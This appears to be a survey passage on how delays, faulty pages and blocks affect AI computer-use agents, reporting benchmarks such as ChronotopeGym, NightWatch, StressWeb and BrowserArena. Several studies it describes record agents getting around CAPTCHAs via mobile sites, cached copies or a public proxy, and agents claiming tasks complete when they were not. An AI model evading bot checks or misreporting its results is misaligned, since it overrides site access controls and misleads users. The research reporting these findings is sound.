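The 5.3-second delay comes from the notification task. Chen and Wang don't give a separate delay for the balloon, but one of their illustrations shows a click that missed by 84 pixels. At the highest speed they tested, 16 pixels per second, the balloon covers that distance in 5.25 seconds, so 5.3 seconds is a reasonable estimate for the balloon as well.

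With that delay, a balloon moving at 2 pixels per second is about 11 pixels from the click, and one moving at 4 pixels per second is about 21 pixels from it. The agent hit the slower balloon in all 100 trials and missed the faster one in all 100, so the balloon's edge must be between 11 and 21 pixels from its centre.

Because of this sharp threshold, the same agent can score 100% or 0% depending on the speed the researchers chose, so the size of the drop can't predict how often agents fail on real websites.

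### Keep, restart or update

A controller that notices a change during the model call can keep the original action, restart the model on a newer image, or update only the outdated position or value. Chen and Wang tested all three options with Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives the number of successes in 100 trials. Chen and Wang reported no restart result for the displaced button.

| Change during the model call | Keep | Restart | Update |
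|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Named balloon drifts among others at 8 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | – | 100 |

At 2 pixels per second, clicks always hit the balloon without restarts and always missed with them. The controller restarts the model when the balloon has moved six pixels, which takes three seconds at that speed. The extra call adds up to 6.1 seconds, so the click arrives about 11.4 seconds after the task began. If the new click relies on the image that triggered the restart, that image is about 8.4 seconds old when the click arrives, and the balloon has moved about 17 pixels since. Even if the controller takes a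 new image just before the second call, the balloon moves about 12 pixels during those 6.1 seconds, slightly more than the 11 pixels it moves before the original click.

The exact margin is uncertain because Chen and Wang don't give the balloon's size. Restarting doesn't help with steady movement because a new image resets the delay to zero, but the delay grows again during the next model call. At 1 pixel per second, the balloon takes six seconds to move far enough to trigger a restart, so the original click probably arrives first.

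Restarting works when the page changes once and then stays still. The second model call receives the balloon's new position or the new login code, and the agent has time to respond before anything else changes.

Updating keeps the decision to click the balloon and takes only the position from the latest image. The update takes about a thousandth of a second. Even at 16 pixels per second, the balloon takes about 0.7 seconds to move 11 pixels, so a position a few hundredths of a second old is still accurate enough. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, benefited less, improving from 0% to 69% at 8 pixels per second.

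An update can't fix an order to buy after the trading signal has changed to "sell", because the action itself is wrong. The controller has to call the model again, which works only if the signal then stays the same for long enough.

Updating also requires software that can identify what to update. Chen and Wang wrote a separate method for each kind of task, such as finding the balloon or reading the code, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Web harnesses that click named elements already update a button's position without a task-specific method, but they have no general way to update a code the agent has to type.

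### How much of the delay comes from the harness

Chen and Wang built these options into a controller called Chronotope and compared it with Agent S3, an existing agent that uses extra model calls to review its progress and locate targets. When both used the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope's median response time was 85.5% shorter. When the notification stayed up for 16 seconds, Chronotope succeeded in 100% of trials and Agent S3 in 88%. At eight seconds, Chronotope still succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none. At one second, both failed.

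Chronotope was faster mainly because it wrote less. Agent S3 spent 52% of its response time writing checks, analysis and plans, and another 16% on two calls to a separate model that located the target. Chronotope generated text slightly more slowly, taking 84 milliseconds per token compared with Agent S3's 80. Moving Chronotope's control software from the processor to the graphics card, a prominent part of its design, reduced the total time by only 2.4%.

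An agent can be slow even with a fast model if its harness requires the model to generate a lot of text. On 16 longer tasks from DynaCU-Bench, Agent S3 spent about 26 seconds per turn on model calls, mostly writing and reviewing plans.

This comparison changes more than the timing, because Chronotope also gives the same model a shorter prompt and asks it for less reasoning. This does little harm on tasks that need a single click, but longer tasks may need the planning that Chronotope leaves out. Chronotope solved at most 49 of the 100 DynaCU-Bench tasks, despite nearly perfect scores on its own tasks. Weak planning may not explain all of those failures, since many DynaCU-Bench tasks also depend on speech.

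All the tests ran on one graphics processor that produced about 12 tokens per second, while Tang and colleagues treat 64 as a practical speed for current models. A faster server would let the same agent meet shorter deadlines and hit faster balloons.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

ChronotopeGym uses artificial tasks, mostly small open models and a controller the researchers built themselves. Other groups have found similar drops with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, which Tang and colleagues tested. They gave the models a list of clickable elements, so poor aim is less likely to explain the results.

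The AI judge in that study attributed 41% of the failed live runs it could classify to problems with time. These included reasoning for too long, acting when the model should have waited or the reverse (13%), and failing to follow a change (9%). These figures don't show how many failures the interface caused. In one case, the model received a screen showing that a cancelled cruise had become bookable again, waited ten seconds and moved on without closing it. Better judgement could have prevented that failure, since the model had the information. However, slow servers may have caused some of the unfinished runs, which made up another 21% of failures.

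In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pausing the game, using 103 tasks modelled on missions in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The agent controls a character or vehicle with a keyboard and mouse and sees the game through screenshots. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol completed 62.1% of the tasks when the game was paused during each model call and 39.8% when it kept running.

The loss depended on whether the task could wait while the model was thinking. Success stayed at 100% for walking to a destination and moving through buildings, and at 93% for climbing. It fell to zero for following a target, stopping a moving vehicle and escaping the police. Those three groups account for about 10 of the 23 tasks lost. The rest were driving and water tasks, which probably failed because a car or boat can go off course while the model thinks.

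The model still failed many other tasks when the game was paused. It stopped the vehicle in only 15% of the interception tasks and escaped the police in 19%, compared with 82% and 81% for people. It completed none of the flying tasks.

Chen and colleagues also varied how long each action could last while keeping the game paused during model calls. Cutting the maximum length from one second to half a second raised success from 62.1% to 66.3%, with the largest gains in following and interception. The agent could see the results of its actions sooner, but it needed almost twice as many turns. Observation problems can therefore still occur when the game is paused for model calls, because it moves during each action.

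These are game tasks, and steering a car requires more frequent corrections than filling in a form. Still, the results come from a much stronger model and support ChronotopeGym's main result that delay does the most damage when the situation keeps changing and the agent can't simply wait.

### How NightWatch changes the timing

NightWatch tests timing on tasks that other researchers designed. It adds a small "watcher" model with 0.8 billion parameters to an existing agent and leaves the agent's own model, instructions and available actions unchanged. The harness samples the screen ten times a second. When something changes, the watcher answers questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the page is still loading. Simple rules turn its answers into three kinds of intervention:

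1. **Interrupt.** If a dialog, error message or different page appears while the agent is reasoning, the harness stops the model call and starts again from the current screenshot.
2. **Void.** If the target has disappeared, changed or become covered just before the action, the harness cancels the action and asks the agent to decide again.
3. **Wake.** After an action, the harness ends the wait as soon as the watcher judges that the page is ready. The longest possible wait is ten seconds.

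Su and colleagues used recordings to train the watcher to tell a finished page from one that has only paused. They labelled a recorded screen as settled only if nothing significant changed during the following second. In a validation test on screens that had not visibly changed after an action, the watcher ended the wait on 183 of 196 settled screens. It ended the wait too early at 1 of 201 moments when more changes were coming.

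This training saved time on OSWorld-Verified. NightWatch spent 113 seconds per task outside the agent's model calls, while a version that waited only for the pixels to stop changing spent 180 seconds in a separate run.

### Better timing on ordinary desktop tasks

Su and colleagues ran 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks three times with each of two models: MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a large model from Xiaomi, and Qwen3.8-27B, which Chen and Wang also used.

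| Measure | MiMo, plain agent | MiMo, NightWatch | Qwen, plain agent | Qwen, NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps based on a premature screenshot | 9.6% | 2.6% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| Steps with a stale action | 17.4% | 8.3% | 17.2% | 11.8% |
| Time outside model calls, per task | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
| Success rate | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |

With MiMo, NightWatch removed about three-quarters of the premature screenshots and half of the stale actions, but it succeeded in only five more runs out of 300, a gain of 1.7 points. That gain could easily be due to chance, because the plain agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between runs. The gain with Qwen is also too small to be reliable.

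This suggests that few of the mistimed steps had caused failures. When Su and colleagues counted only changes around the target, the share of affected actions fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. NightWatch cancelled three actions per 100 tasks, so it had few chances to prevent a failure.

The large reductions in premature and stale steps also depend partly on how Su and colleagues measured them. They detected screen changes with the same pixel test that NightWatch uses to decide when to intervene. A system that waits until this test detects no change will do well on a measure based on the same test. The success rate, which doesn't depend on the pixel test, hardly changed.

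The clearest benefit was speed. With MiMo, time outside model calls fell by a third (p = 0.026). Total task time fell by only 8%, from 666 to 615 seconds, because the model's reasoning took up most of it.

### Better timing on changing pages

Su and colleagues also tested NightWatch on the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't depend on sound. The success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with MiMo and stayed at 34.7% with Qwen. The MiMo gain is seven more successful runs out of 147. Scores varied by four or five points between runs, so this gain could also be due to chance.

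MiMo solved the same number of tasks at least once in three attempts with and without NightWatch, 26 of 49. If the gain is real, it came from solving some tasks more consistently, not from solving more tasks.

One such task was a whack-a-mole game. The agent saw a mole in the centre hole but took almost five seconds to produce a click, and by then the mole had moved. NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent found the mole in another hole and hit it. The agent completed this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it. Restarting worked here because the mole stayed in its new hole long enough for another model call.

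Su and colleagues also removed one intervention at a time, again with MiMo:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All three interventions | 44.2% |
| Without wake (waits for still pixels) | 38.1% |
| Without void | 36.1% |
| Without interrupt | 30.6% |
| No interventions (fixed two-second wait) | 33.3% |

The last row should closely match the plain agent, which scored 39.5% in the main test, because both wait two seconds after an action. But Su and colleagues rebuilt the wait inside NightWatch's software and ran it separately. The two similar setups differ by six points, so a gain of less than five points is uncertain.

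The version without interrupts also did slightly worse than the one with no interventions. This may be due to chance, or it may be because, without interrupts, the harness lets the model finish reasoning about an old page and can then cancel its action, wasting the whole call.

### The retest of AOI and PUSV

Su and colleagues compared NightWatch with two earlier methods. Li and Shi's AOI adds frames captured between the usual screenshots, and Xu's PUSV compares screenshots just before each click. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

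| Model | Tasks | Plain agent | AOI | PUSV | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | OSWorld-Verified | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OSWorld-Verified | 56.3% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 58.7% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 49 changing pages | 39.5% | 37.4% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49 changing pages | 34.7% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 34.7% |

AOI did not improve results with either model, although it had added 44 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Li and Shi's original study. The two findings are compatible because Su and colleagues gave every method only screenshots and the history of the run. This removed the element list and the sound, which had probably produced most of AOI's original gain.

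The retest therefore measures only whether extra frames and written notes about them help on silent pages. They didn't help these two models. AOI also supplied few extra frames, about one for every five steps on video tasks and about one for every three on tasks with brief notifications. On OSWorld-Verified, it raised the cost of MiMo's model calls by 52%.

PUSV did slightly better than the plain agent on OSWorld-Verified and worse on the changing pages, though all of these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. With MiMo, it did worse mainly on live dashboards, where success fell from 70% to 52%, and brief notifications, where it fell from 37% to 20%. PUSV has the same weakness as the restart option in ChronotopeGym, because each cancelled click requires another model call, and the notification may be gone by the time the agent has decided again.

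Xu designed PUSV to stop malicious software from redirecting an agent's clicks. A strict check makes sense for that purpose because a false alarm does less harm than a fraudulent payment, but such a check is less suited to a live dashboard.

The comparison also favours NightWatch in one respect. Its developers ran the tests and rebuilt PUSV from Xu's description, so they had more opportunity to tune their own system than the other two. However, they used the same watcher and settings on both benchmarks and trained the watcher without any benchmark tasks, which makes it less likely that NightWatch was simply fitted to the tests.

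### Which tasks remained unsolved

Su and colleagues examined the tasks that failed in every run, both with and without NightWatch. OSWorld-Verified had 11 such tasks, six of which involved several programs. Without NightWatch, the agent stopped with a wrong result in 27 of its 33 runs on these tasks and reached the step limit in the other six. With NightWatch, it stopped with a wrong result in 26 runs. Stopping before the step limit with a wrong result points to a capability limit. Premature screenshots were less common on these tasks than on the benchmark as a whole, at 5.9% of steps, and reducing them to 3.5% produced no successes.

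The plain agent failed in at least 100 of its 300 runs with each model, so most of its failures came from outside these 11 tasks, on tasks that it or NightWatch solved at least once. The analysis doesn't show why those runs failed. Both models also scored well below the best current agents on OSWorld-Verified, partly because Su and colleagues used the benchmark's simple standard agent. Stronger systems may fail for different reasons.

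By contrast, 21 of the 49 tasks on changing pages failed in every run, including six with brief notifications, five with carousels and five games. With NightWatch, 53 of the 63 runs on these 21 tasks reached the time limit, and the agent gave a wrong answer in the other ten. The model spent 9.1 seconds generating text for each step, which was often longer than the relevant information stayed on the screen.

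Reaching the time limit doesn't prove that delay caused the failure, because an agent that doesn't understand a task can also keep trying until time runs out. Su and colleagues did not do paused runs of the same 21 tasks, which would show how many the model could solve without time pressure. They do give a plausible reason why NightWatch couldn't help. Interrupting or cancelling gives the model a newer screenshot but doesn't make its next answer any faster. If the page changes again within nine seconds, that answer will also be out of date. Updating the pending action might correct some of these clicks, as it did with the balloon, but NightWatch can only cancel an action and ask for another.

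## Slow, broken and blocked pages

Better timing can't help an agent if a page never finishes loading, shows an error or blocks access. People get past many of these problems by waiting, refreshing or closing a pop-up. An agent could often do the same, so when it fails, both the website and the agent's response contribute to the failure.

### Which obstacles an agent should get past

Most everyday faults are temporary or easy to remove. A server may take 20 seconds to respond, a button may not work because a script failed to load, or a consent banner may cover the page.

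Other obstacles, such as login walls, paywalls and CAPTCHAs (tests meant to tell people from programs), keep some visitors out deliberately, so retrying doesn't help. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out an access policy for these cases. An agent must not solve a human-verification check on the user's behalf, extract hidden text from behind a paywall or disguise its identity. It may log in with a password the user has supplied. Otherwise, it should find the content at a legitimate source, ask the user for help or report that it can't do the task.

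The error message doesn't always show whether an obstacle is temporary or lasting. For example, websites send the code 429, "too many requests", to visitors who load pages too quickly. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) lists it among temporary errors that a refresh should clear, while Liu, Sun and colleagues list it among lasting barriers. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test for agents that call software tools, separates a soft limit, which a retry can clear, from an account suspension, which a retry can't clear. An agent that sees the message for the first time can't know which it faces, so it makes sense to wait and retry only once or twice.

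### Adding faults to existing benchmarks

Fault injection means deliberately causing faults in a working system to see how well it copes. WAREX does this with a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the agent's browser and the website:

1. The browser requests a page through the proxy.
2. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against rules that state which pages to disturb, how and how often.
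3. The proxy returns the website's real response, delays it or replaces it.
4. The agent sees the result and chooses its next action.

Researchers can add faults to a benchmark without rebuilding it, because the website and the agent's code stay the same. Kara and colleagues tested three kinds of fault. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. For a server error, it returned the code 500. For a script fault, it delayed the page's scripts by ten seconds, which left some buttons and images missing or broken.

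They tested three agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. SteP attempted 660 WebArena tasks, a demonstration agent 112 tasks on REAL's copies of popular websites, and the WebVoyager agent 643 tasks on live websites. In some runs, they also prompted the agent to refresh the page after a temporary error instead of going to Google.

| Agent | No fault | Network error | Network error, refresh prompt | Server error | Server error, refresh prompt |
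|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteP | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL demonstration agent | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

Without the refresh prompt, SteP usually quit early, and its average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network error. WebVoyager handled server errors better because its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, but that doesn't help if the connection itself seems to be down.

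The refresh prompt restored almost all of WebVoyager's success after network errors. The fault and the model were the same, so GPT-4o could recover but usually didn't without the prompt. The gain after server errors is less certain, because the paper's table shows 11 points while its text gives 0.25%. On REAL, the prompt lengthened runs with network errors from 6.3 steps to 19.0, but the agent solved one task fewer.

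Delayed scripts barely affected WebVoyager, whose success rate rose by 2%. They did more harm on WebArena and REAL, where pages load fewer scripts, so each delay affects more of the page. The two agents that control the browser through Playwright did notably worse once delays passed five seconds. WebVoyager, which uses Selenium instead, declined only after 30 seconds. The agents also used different websites, so this doesn't prove that Selenium handles delays better.

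GPT-4o dates from 2024 and two of the three agents started from low scores, so current agents may lose less.

A harness can also retry without involving the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a test where each tool call has a 20% chance of a fault. The test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for 10.5% of faulty calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so 2.1% of all calls fail permanently. Over 20 calls, the chance of avoiding any permanent failure is about 65% with retries and 1% without them. Automatic retries suit loading a page, but they are risky for placing an order because the first attempt may have gone through.

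### Clicks that fail and pop-ups that interrupt

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran each task in a clean version and six disturbed ones. In one disturbed version, every click or text entry had a 35% chance of doing nothing. In another, pop-up windows interrupted the task.

If 35% of actions fail, someone who repeats each failed action until it works needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, attempts per action, so a seven-step task takes about 10.8 steps. The human participants, who were computer science graduate students, evidently retried in this way. They needed 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 10.3 with failed actions, and they completed every task in both conditions.

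The agents took an average of 62 steps even on the clean sites. The table shows the share of checkpoints each model passed, so partial progress counts.

| Model | Clean | Failed actions | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.0% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 51.3% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 45.5% | 39.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 47.7% | 42.3% |
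| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7% | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7% | 40.1% | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.5% |

Failed actions lowered the models' scores by about eight points on average, and pop-ups by about eleven. Distorted layouts lowered them by about eight points and cluttered page code by about four. The largest drop came when some buttons required a double click. The average score fell to 26.2% when the page gave no explanation and to 31.3% when it stated the new rule. Most of the drop to 31.3% points to a capability limit, because the agents had been given the rule.

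The agents repeated an action immediately at least once in 58% of clean runs, 83% of runs with failed actions and 96% of runs with an unexplained double-click requirement. One agent performed the same action 92 times in a row. Repeating a click is the right response if it failed by chance but useless if the button needs a double click, so recovery also depends on noticing when a retry isn't working.

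### Delays, error pages and phone calls

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults on saved copies of real websites and on Android apps. It covered 42 types of fault, 207 tasks and seven agent frameworks (the harness and prompts around a model). Six frameworks ran GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use ran Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent attempted each task three times with the fault and three times without it, and passed in each condition if at least one attempt succeeded.

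| Kind of fault | Example | Relative drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | a page that takes a long time to load | 35.3% |
| Misleading content | a misleading title | 26.7% |
| Altered controls | scrolling that jumps between sections | 23.1% |
| Appearance | very small text | 16.0% |

The timing faults on websites were long loading times, loading errors, sudden redirects, a misleading progress bar and a "retry" button that always led back to the same error. On phones, they were incoming calls and pop-up alerts. The phone interruptions did the most harm, with relative drops in success of up to 100%. However, the benchmark has only 35 phone tasks for seven types of fault, or about five per type, and even without faults the agents solved only 40% of the phone tasks, so a 100% drop could mean just a few failed tasks.

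Each run ended after ten steps, so every wait or refresh used a tenth of the agent's steps. People completed a sample of the tasks within this limit, which shows that recovery was possible. Still, a longer limit might have reduced the harm from timing faults.

The framework made a large difference even with the same model. When there were no faults, two phone agents, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent, each solved 14 of the 35 tasks. With faults, Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent three. On websites, faults caused a relative drop in success of 13.8% to 42.9% across frameworks running GPT-5.5. Recovery therefore depends partly on the framework, which controls what the model sees and how it can act.

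Under faults, Self-Operating Computer was the most successful agent and departed furthest from its usual sequence of actions, while AppAgent was the least successful and departed least. Wu and colleagues suggest that Self-Operating Computer kept revising its plan, and that AppAgent may have stopped early or made few attempts to recover.

### Consent banners on a real website

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) found that consent banners stopped many agents. It gave five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner. Another model, o4-mini, then judged from the logs what had happened.

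| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Marked the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

For Claude and Llama, noticing the banner was not the problem. Both saw it in nearly every run but rarely closed it.

DeepSeek-R1 received no screenshots and never noticed the banner, yet it marked the most tasks complete. Anupam and colleagues conclude that the model misled users. But many of the tasks only asked for headlines, and the harness gave the model the page's elements as text, which a banner doesn't necessarily hide. The study recorded whether an agent claimed success, not whether it succeeded, so some of DeepSeek-R1's answers may have been correct.

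The kind of pop-up also affects how agents respond. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups with a close button, but when a pop-up offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked "accept" in 97% of 112 tasks and Qwen2.5-VL in 87%. Both models could see the pop-up, so these clicks were errors of judgement.

### Blocks that agents should respect

Anupam and colleagues also gave the five models 220 tasks on Expedia, a travel website that reliably showed their agents a CAPTCHA. o4-mini tried the widest range of ways around it, including the mobile site (59% of tasks), Google's stored copy (45%) and occasionally a public proxy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to another website in 60% of tasks. The researchers describe o4-mini as better at getting around CAPTCHAs, although they counted the methods each model tried and not how often they worked.

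Using a proxy to evade a bot check looks more like a violation of the *AgentHeal* policy than a sign of skill. Switching websites is allowed, but the user asked for Expedia and prices may differ elsewhere, so the agent should say which site its answer came from.

Liu, Sun and colleagues built 855 tasks that test whether agents respond properly to a blocked page. If an exact copy of the blocked page is available elsewhere, the agent must use it. If only another version is available, such as an early draft of a published article, the agent may use it but must say so. If neither is available, the agent must decline to answer and name the obstacle. Any answer fails if the agent violates a policy.

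Average success fell from 89.4% without blocks to 43.7% with them. An agent could still earn full credit by honestly reporting that a task was impossible, so the blocks alone don't explain the drop. Agents accepted pages that only resembled the right one, broke the policy or kept retrying, and they rarely asked the user for help.

### Why one failure can have two causes

When an agent gives up at a temporary error page, the counterfactual test often classifies this as an interface failure, even if the agent could have recovered by refreshing the page. Fixing either the page or the agent's response would have prevented the failure.

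With Kara and colleagues' refresh prompt, WebVoyager completed most of the tasks it had lost, with no repair to the website or change to the model. Comparing clean and faulty runs shows how much harm a fault does. To find out how much of that harm is avoidable, researchers have to compare different agents, or agents and people, under the same fault.

### Do better models recover more often?

The best comparison is in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models on 519 tasks, first on normal websites and then with a fault that a competent user could work around, such as a slow response, a temporary error or a false "Saved" message. All six models used the same harness, with a limit of 40 actions per run.

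| Model | Normal website | With a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 15.2% |

Each company's stronger model solved more tasks than its smaller model when the website had faults, but it didn't always keep a larger share of its normal success. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 62%, while Gemini 3 Flash kept 67%. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, recovered least often. It failed 68.0% of the tasks it had solved on the normal website, compared with 41.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

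*StressWeb* shows even less of a link. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lowest on clean sites, lost only 3.3 points to failed actions, while GPT-5.2 lost ten. This may be partly because a model that already fails many tasks has less to lose. Better models usually complete more tasks on faulty pages, but mainly because they complete more on clean pages too. The evidence that they are also better at recovering is mixed.

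On a sample of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt success rate fell ten points, from 76.4% to 66.4%, while the six models lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points on the full set.

The models had more trouble with blocked paths than with slow responses. On faults that mainly required patience, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each lost four points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 24, but there were only about 25 such tasks. All six models lost at least 25 points when they had to abandon a blocked path and try another. These results seem to conflict with *RealGUINoise*, where timing faults did the most harm, but that benchmark counts error pages and redirects as timing faults and ended its runs after ten steps.

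False success messages caused the most failures. In these runs, the website displayed a message that a change was saved but stored nothing. An agent could discover this by reloading the page and checking the record. The models still failed 70% of these runs overall, from 62% for the best model to 94% for GPT-5.4-mini. Across all types of fault, in 75% of the failures Yin and colleagues classified for the six models, the agent declared the task finished when a required change was missing.

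## What examined failures show about their causes

The experiments described so far introduce a particular problem and measure its effect, so they don't show how often that problem causes failures in ordinary runs. Several research groups have tried to find out by reading records of failed runs and assigning each failure a cause, but their results differ widely. One group attributed more than half of the failures to the model's reasoning, and another attributed more than half to the websites.

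### Failures on a controlled desktop

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 204 failed runs on OSWorld: 144 by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 30 each by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5. Only 28 were Chrome tasks, although some of the 55 multi-program tasks may also have involved the browser.

Two researchers separately read each run, working back from the wrong result to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. In one spreadsheet task, the finished chart showed points without connecting lines. The researchers traced this to step 21, where the agent treated "Points and Lines" as selected although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. They classed the failure as a perception error.

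Of the failures, 110 (54%) were attributed to task reasoning and control, 36 to perception and 25 to grounding. In another 20, the agent attempted an impossible task instead of reporting that it couldn't be done. The most common reasoning errors were dividing the task into the wrong steps (23), wasting steps on a redundant strategy (21) and misjudging whether the task was finished (18).

The remaining 13 failures had external or system causes. Ten came from faults in the benchmark, and the other three from unexpected system behaviour, a step limit and an unstable environment. The researchers also had a label for valid actions that fail because of the timing of the environment's response, but they never used it. The lack of timing failures fits Su and colleagues' finding that removing most premature screenshots barely changed success on OSWorld.

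The sample's main model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is old. It solved 203 of 361 tasks (56%), while the best agents now score about 90% on OSWorld-Verified. Current agents probably avoid many of the mistakes in the sample, which would change the mix of causes. For example, the ten benchmark faults all occurred in Claude's runs and made up 7% of its examined failures. If those tasks were still faulty, they would account for 28% of the failures of an agent that solved 90% of the same 361 tasks.

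### Failures on live websites

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small agent (four billion parameters) to use live websites. They then read 100 failed runs on Online-Mind2Web by several versions of the agent from different points in training. In 51 runs, the obstacle was a CAPTCHA, restricted access or a page that didn't load, and the agent's approach was usually reasonable.

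The table sorts the failures from both studies into the same groups.

| Cause | Desktop (204 failures) | Live websites (100 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, planning or knowledge | 54% | 27% |
| Attempting an impossible task | 10% | – |
| Misreading the page or missing the target | 30% | 13% |
| Website, access or system problem | 1% | 51% |
| Faulty task or grading | 5% | 9% |

The two agents' own mistakes are more alike than they appear in the table. If we leave out the last two rows and count attempts at impossible tasks as reasoning errors, reasoning accounts for 68% of the failures in both studies (130 of 191 and 27 of 40). The match is partly luck, because a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points. But it suggests that the shares in the table differ mainly because live websites block agents and fail to load, while OSWorld's virtual machines rarely do.

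The browser setup also affects the 51%. The 100 failures came from runs without a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. The agent used this service for its official scores, and the final version completed 67% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. Agents with the service would be blocked less often, so reasoning errors would make up a larger share of their failures.

A blocked run also ends before the agent can make later mistakes. If the blocked tasks were of average difficulty, even the final version would probably have failed about a third of them without the obstacle, so not all 51 runs are interface failures under the counterfactual test. Yang and colleagues don't separate slow pages from deliberate blocks, so the figure can't show how often better timing would have helped.

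Studies that count only failures can't show how often each problem occurs across all tasks. Suppose one agent fails 60% of its tasks and the website causes a tenth of those failures, while another agent fails 10% of its tasks and the website causes half of those failures. The website's share of failures is five times as large for the second agent, but website problems cause the first agent to fail 6% of all its tasks and the second to fail 5%.

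*WebFovea* classifies 100 public tasks on live websites by an agent's best outcome on each task across all its development runs. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, answered about 55 correctly at least once. Another 16 tasks were on sites that the developer's network could not reach. In 13 tasks, the benchmark's reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

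Only three tasks ended with a wrong decision or a path the agent never found. This total could miss many reasoning errors, because a task that the agent failed nine times through poor reasoning and solved once would count as solved.

### Harness faults that look like poor judgement

Early versions of the agent in *WebFovea* often clicked on empty space. The cause was in the harness, which sent 1920 × 1080 screenshots that the model's provider shrank to about 1440 × 810 pixels. The model gave coordinates for the smaller image, but the harness applied them to the full-sized page. A click meant for a button 1,200 pixels from the left edge therefore landed at 900. The developer noticed the fault because none of 1,312 clicks had landed more than 1,440 pixels from the left.

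A version that corrected this fault and made some smaller changes solved 20 of 24 test tasks, up from 8. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 67% to 4%. In another fault, the prompt included instructions for pressing Enter after typing, but the harness never sent the keypress. This affected 22% of the model's typing actions.

Across four competition entries with the same model, changes to the harness raised the official score from 31 to 57 out of 100. Part of the gain came from finishing more tasks before time ran out, and scores on live sites vary between runs. Still, the improvement shows that the misplaced clicks and unsubmitted searches in a log can come from a model that chose correctly. Timing did not cause these faults, since the clicks would have missed even if the page had not changed.

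In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults of this kind in 40 open-source agents, using the versions available on 1 January 2026, and confirmed 335 failures.

| Stage | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | The harness rejects a usable button because something covers its centre. |
| Planning the next step | 104 | The agent repeats an action that changes nothing. |
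| Carrying out the action | 82 | The harness crashes because the model left out a comma between coordinates. |
| Reporting the result | 61 | The harness reports success before the screen has updated. |

Outdated screens explain few of the 88 observation failures. Based on Shao and colleagues' averages for each type of fault, about 74 involved targets that didn't exist, targets located wrongly, or tasks reported as complete without any evidence from the screen. The other 14 or so involved information that the harness did not pass on, such as a window covering the target or a change since the last capture. About 11 failures, or 3% of all failures, are in the category for feedback that arrives too early.

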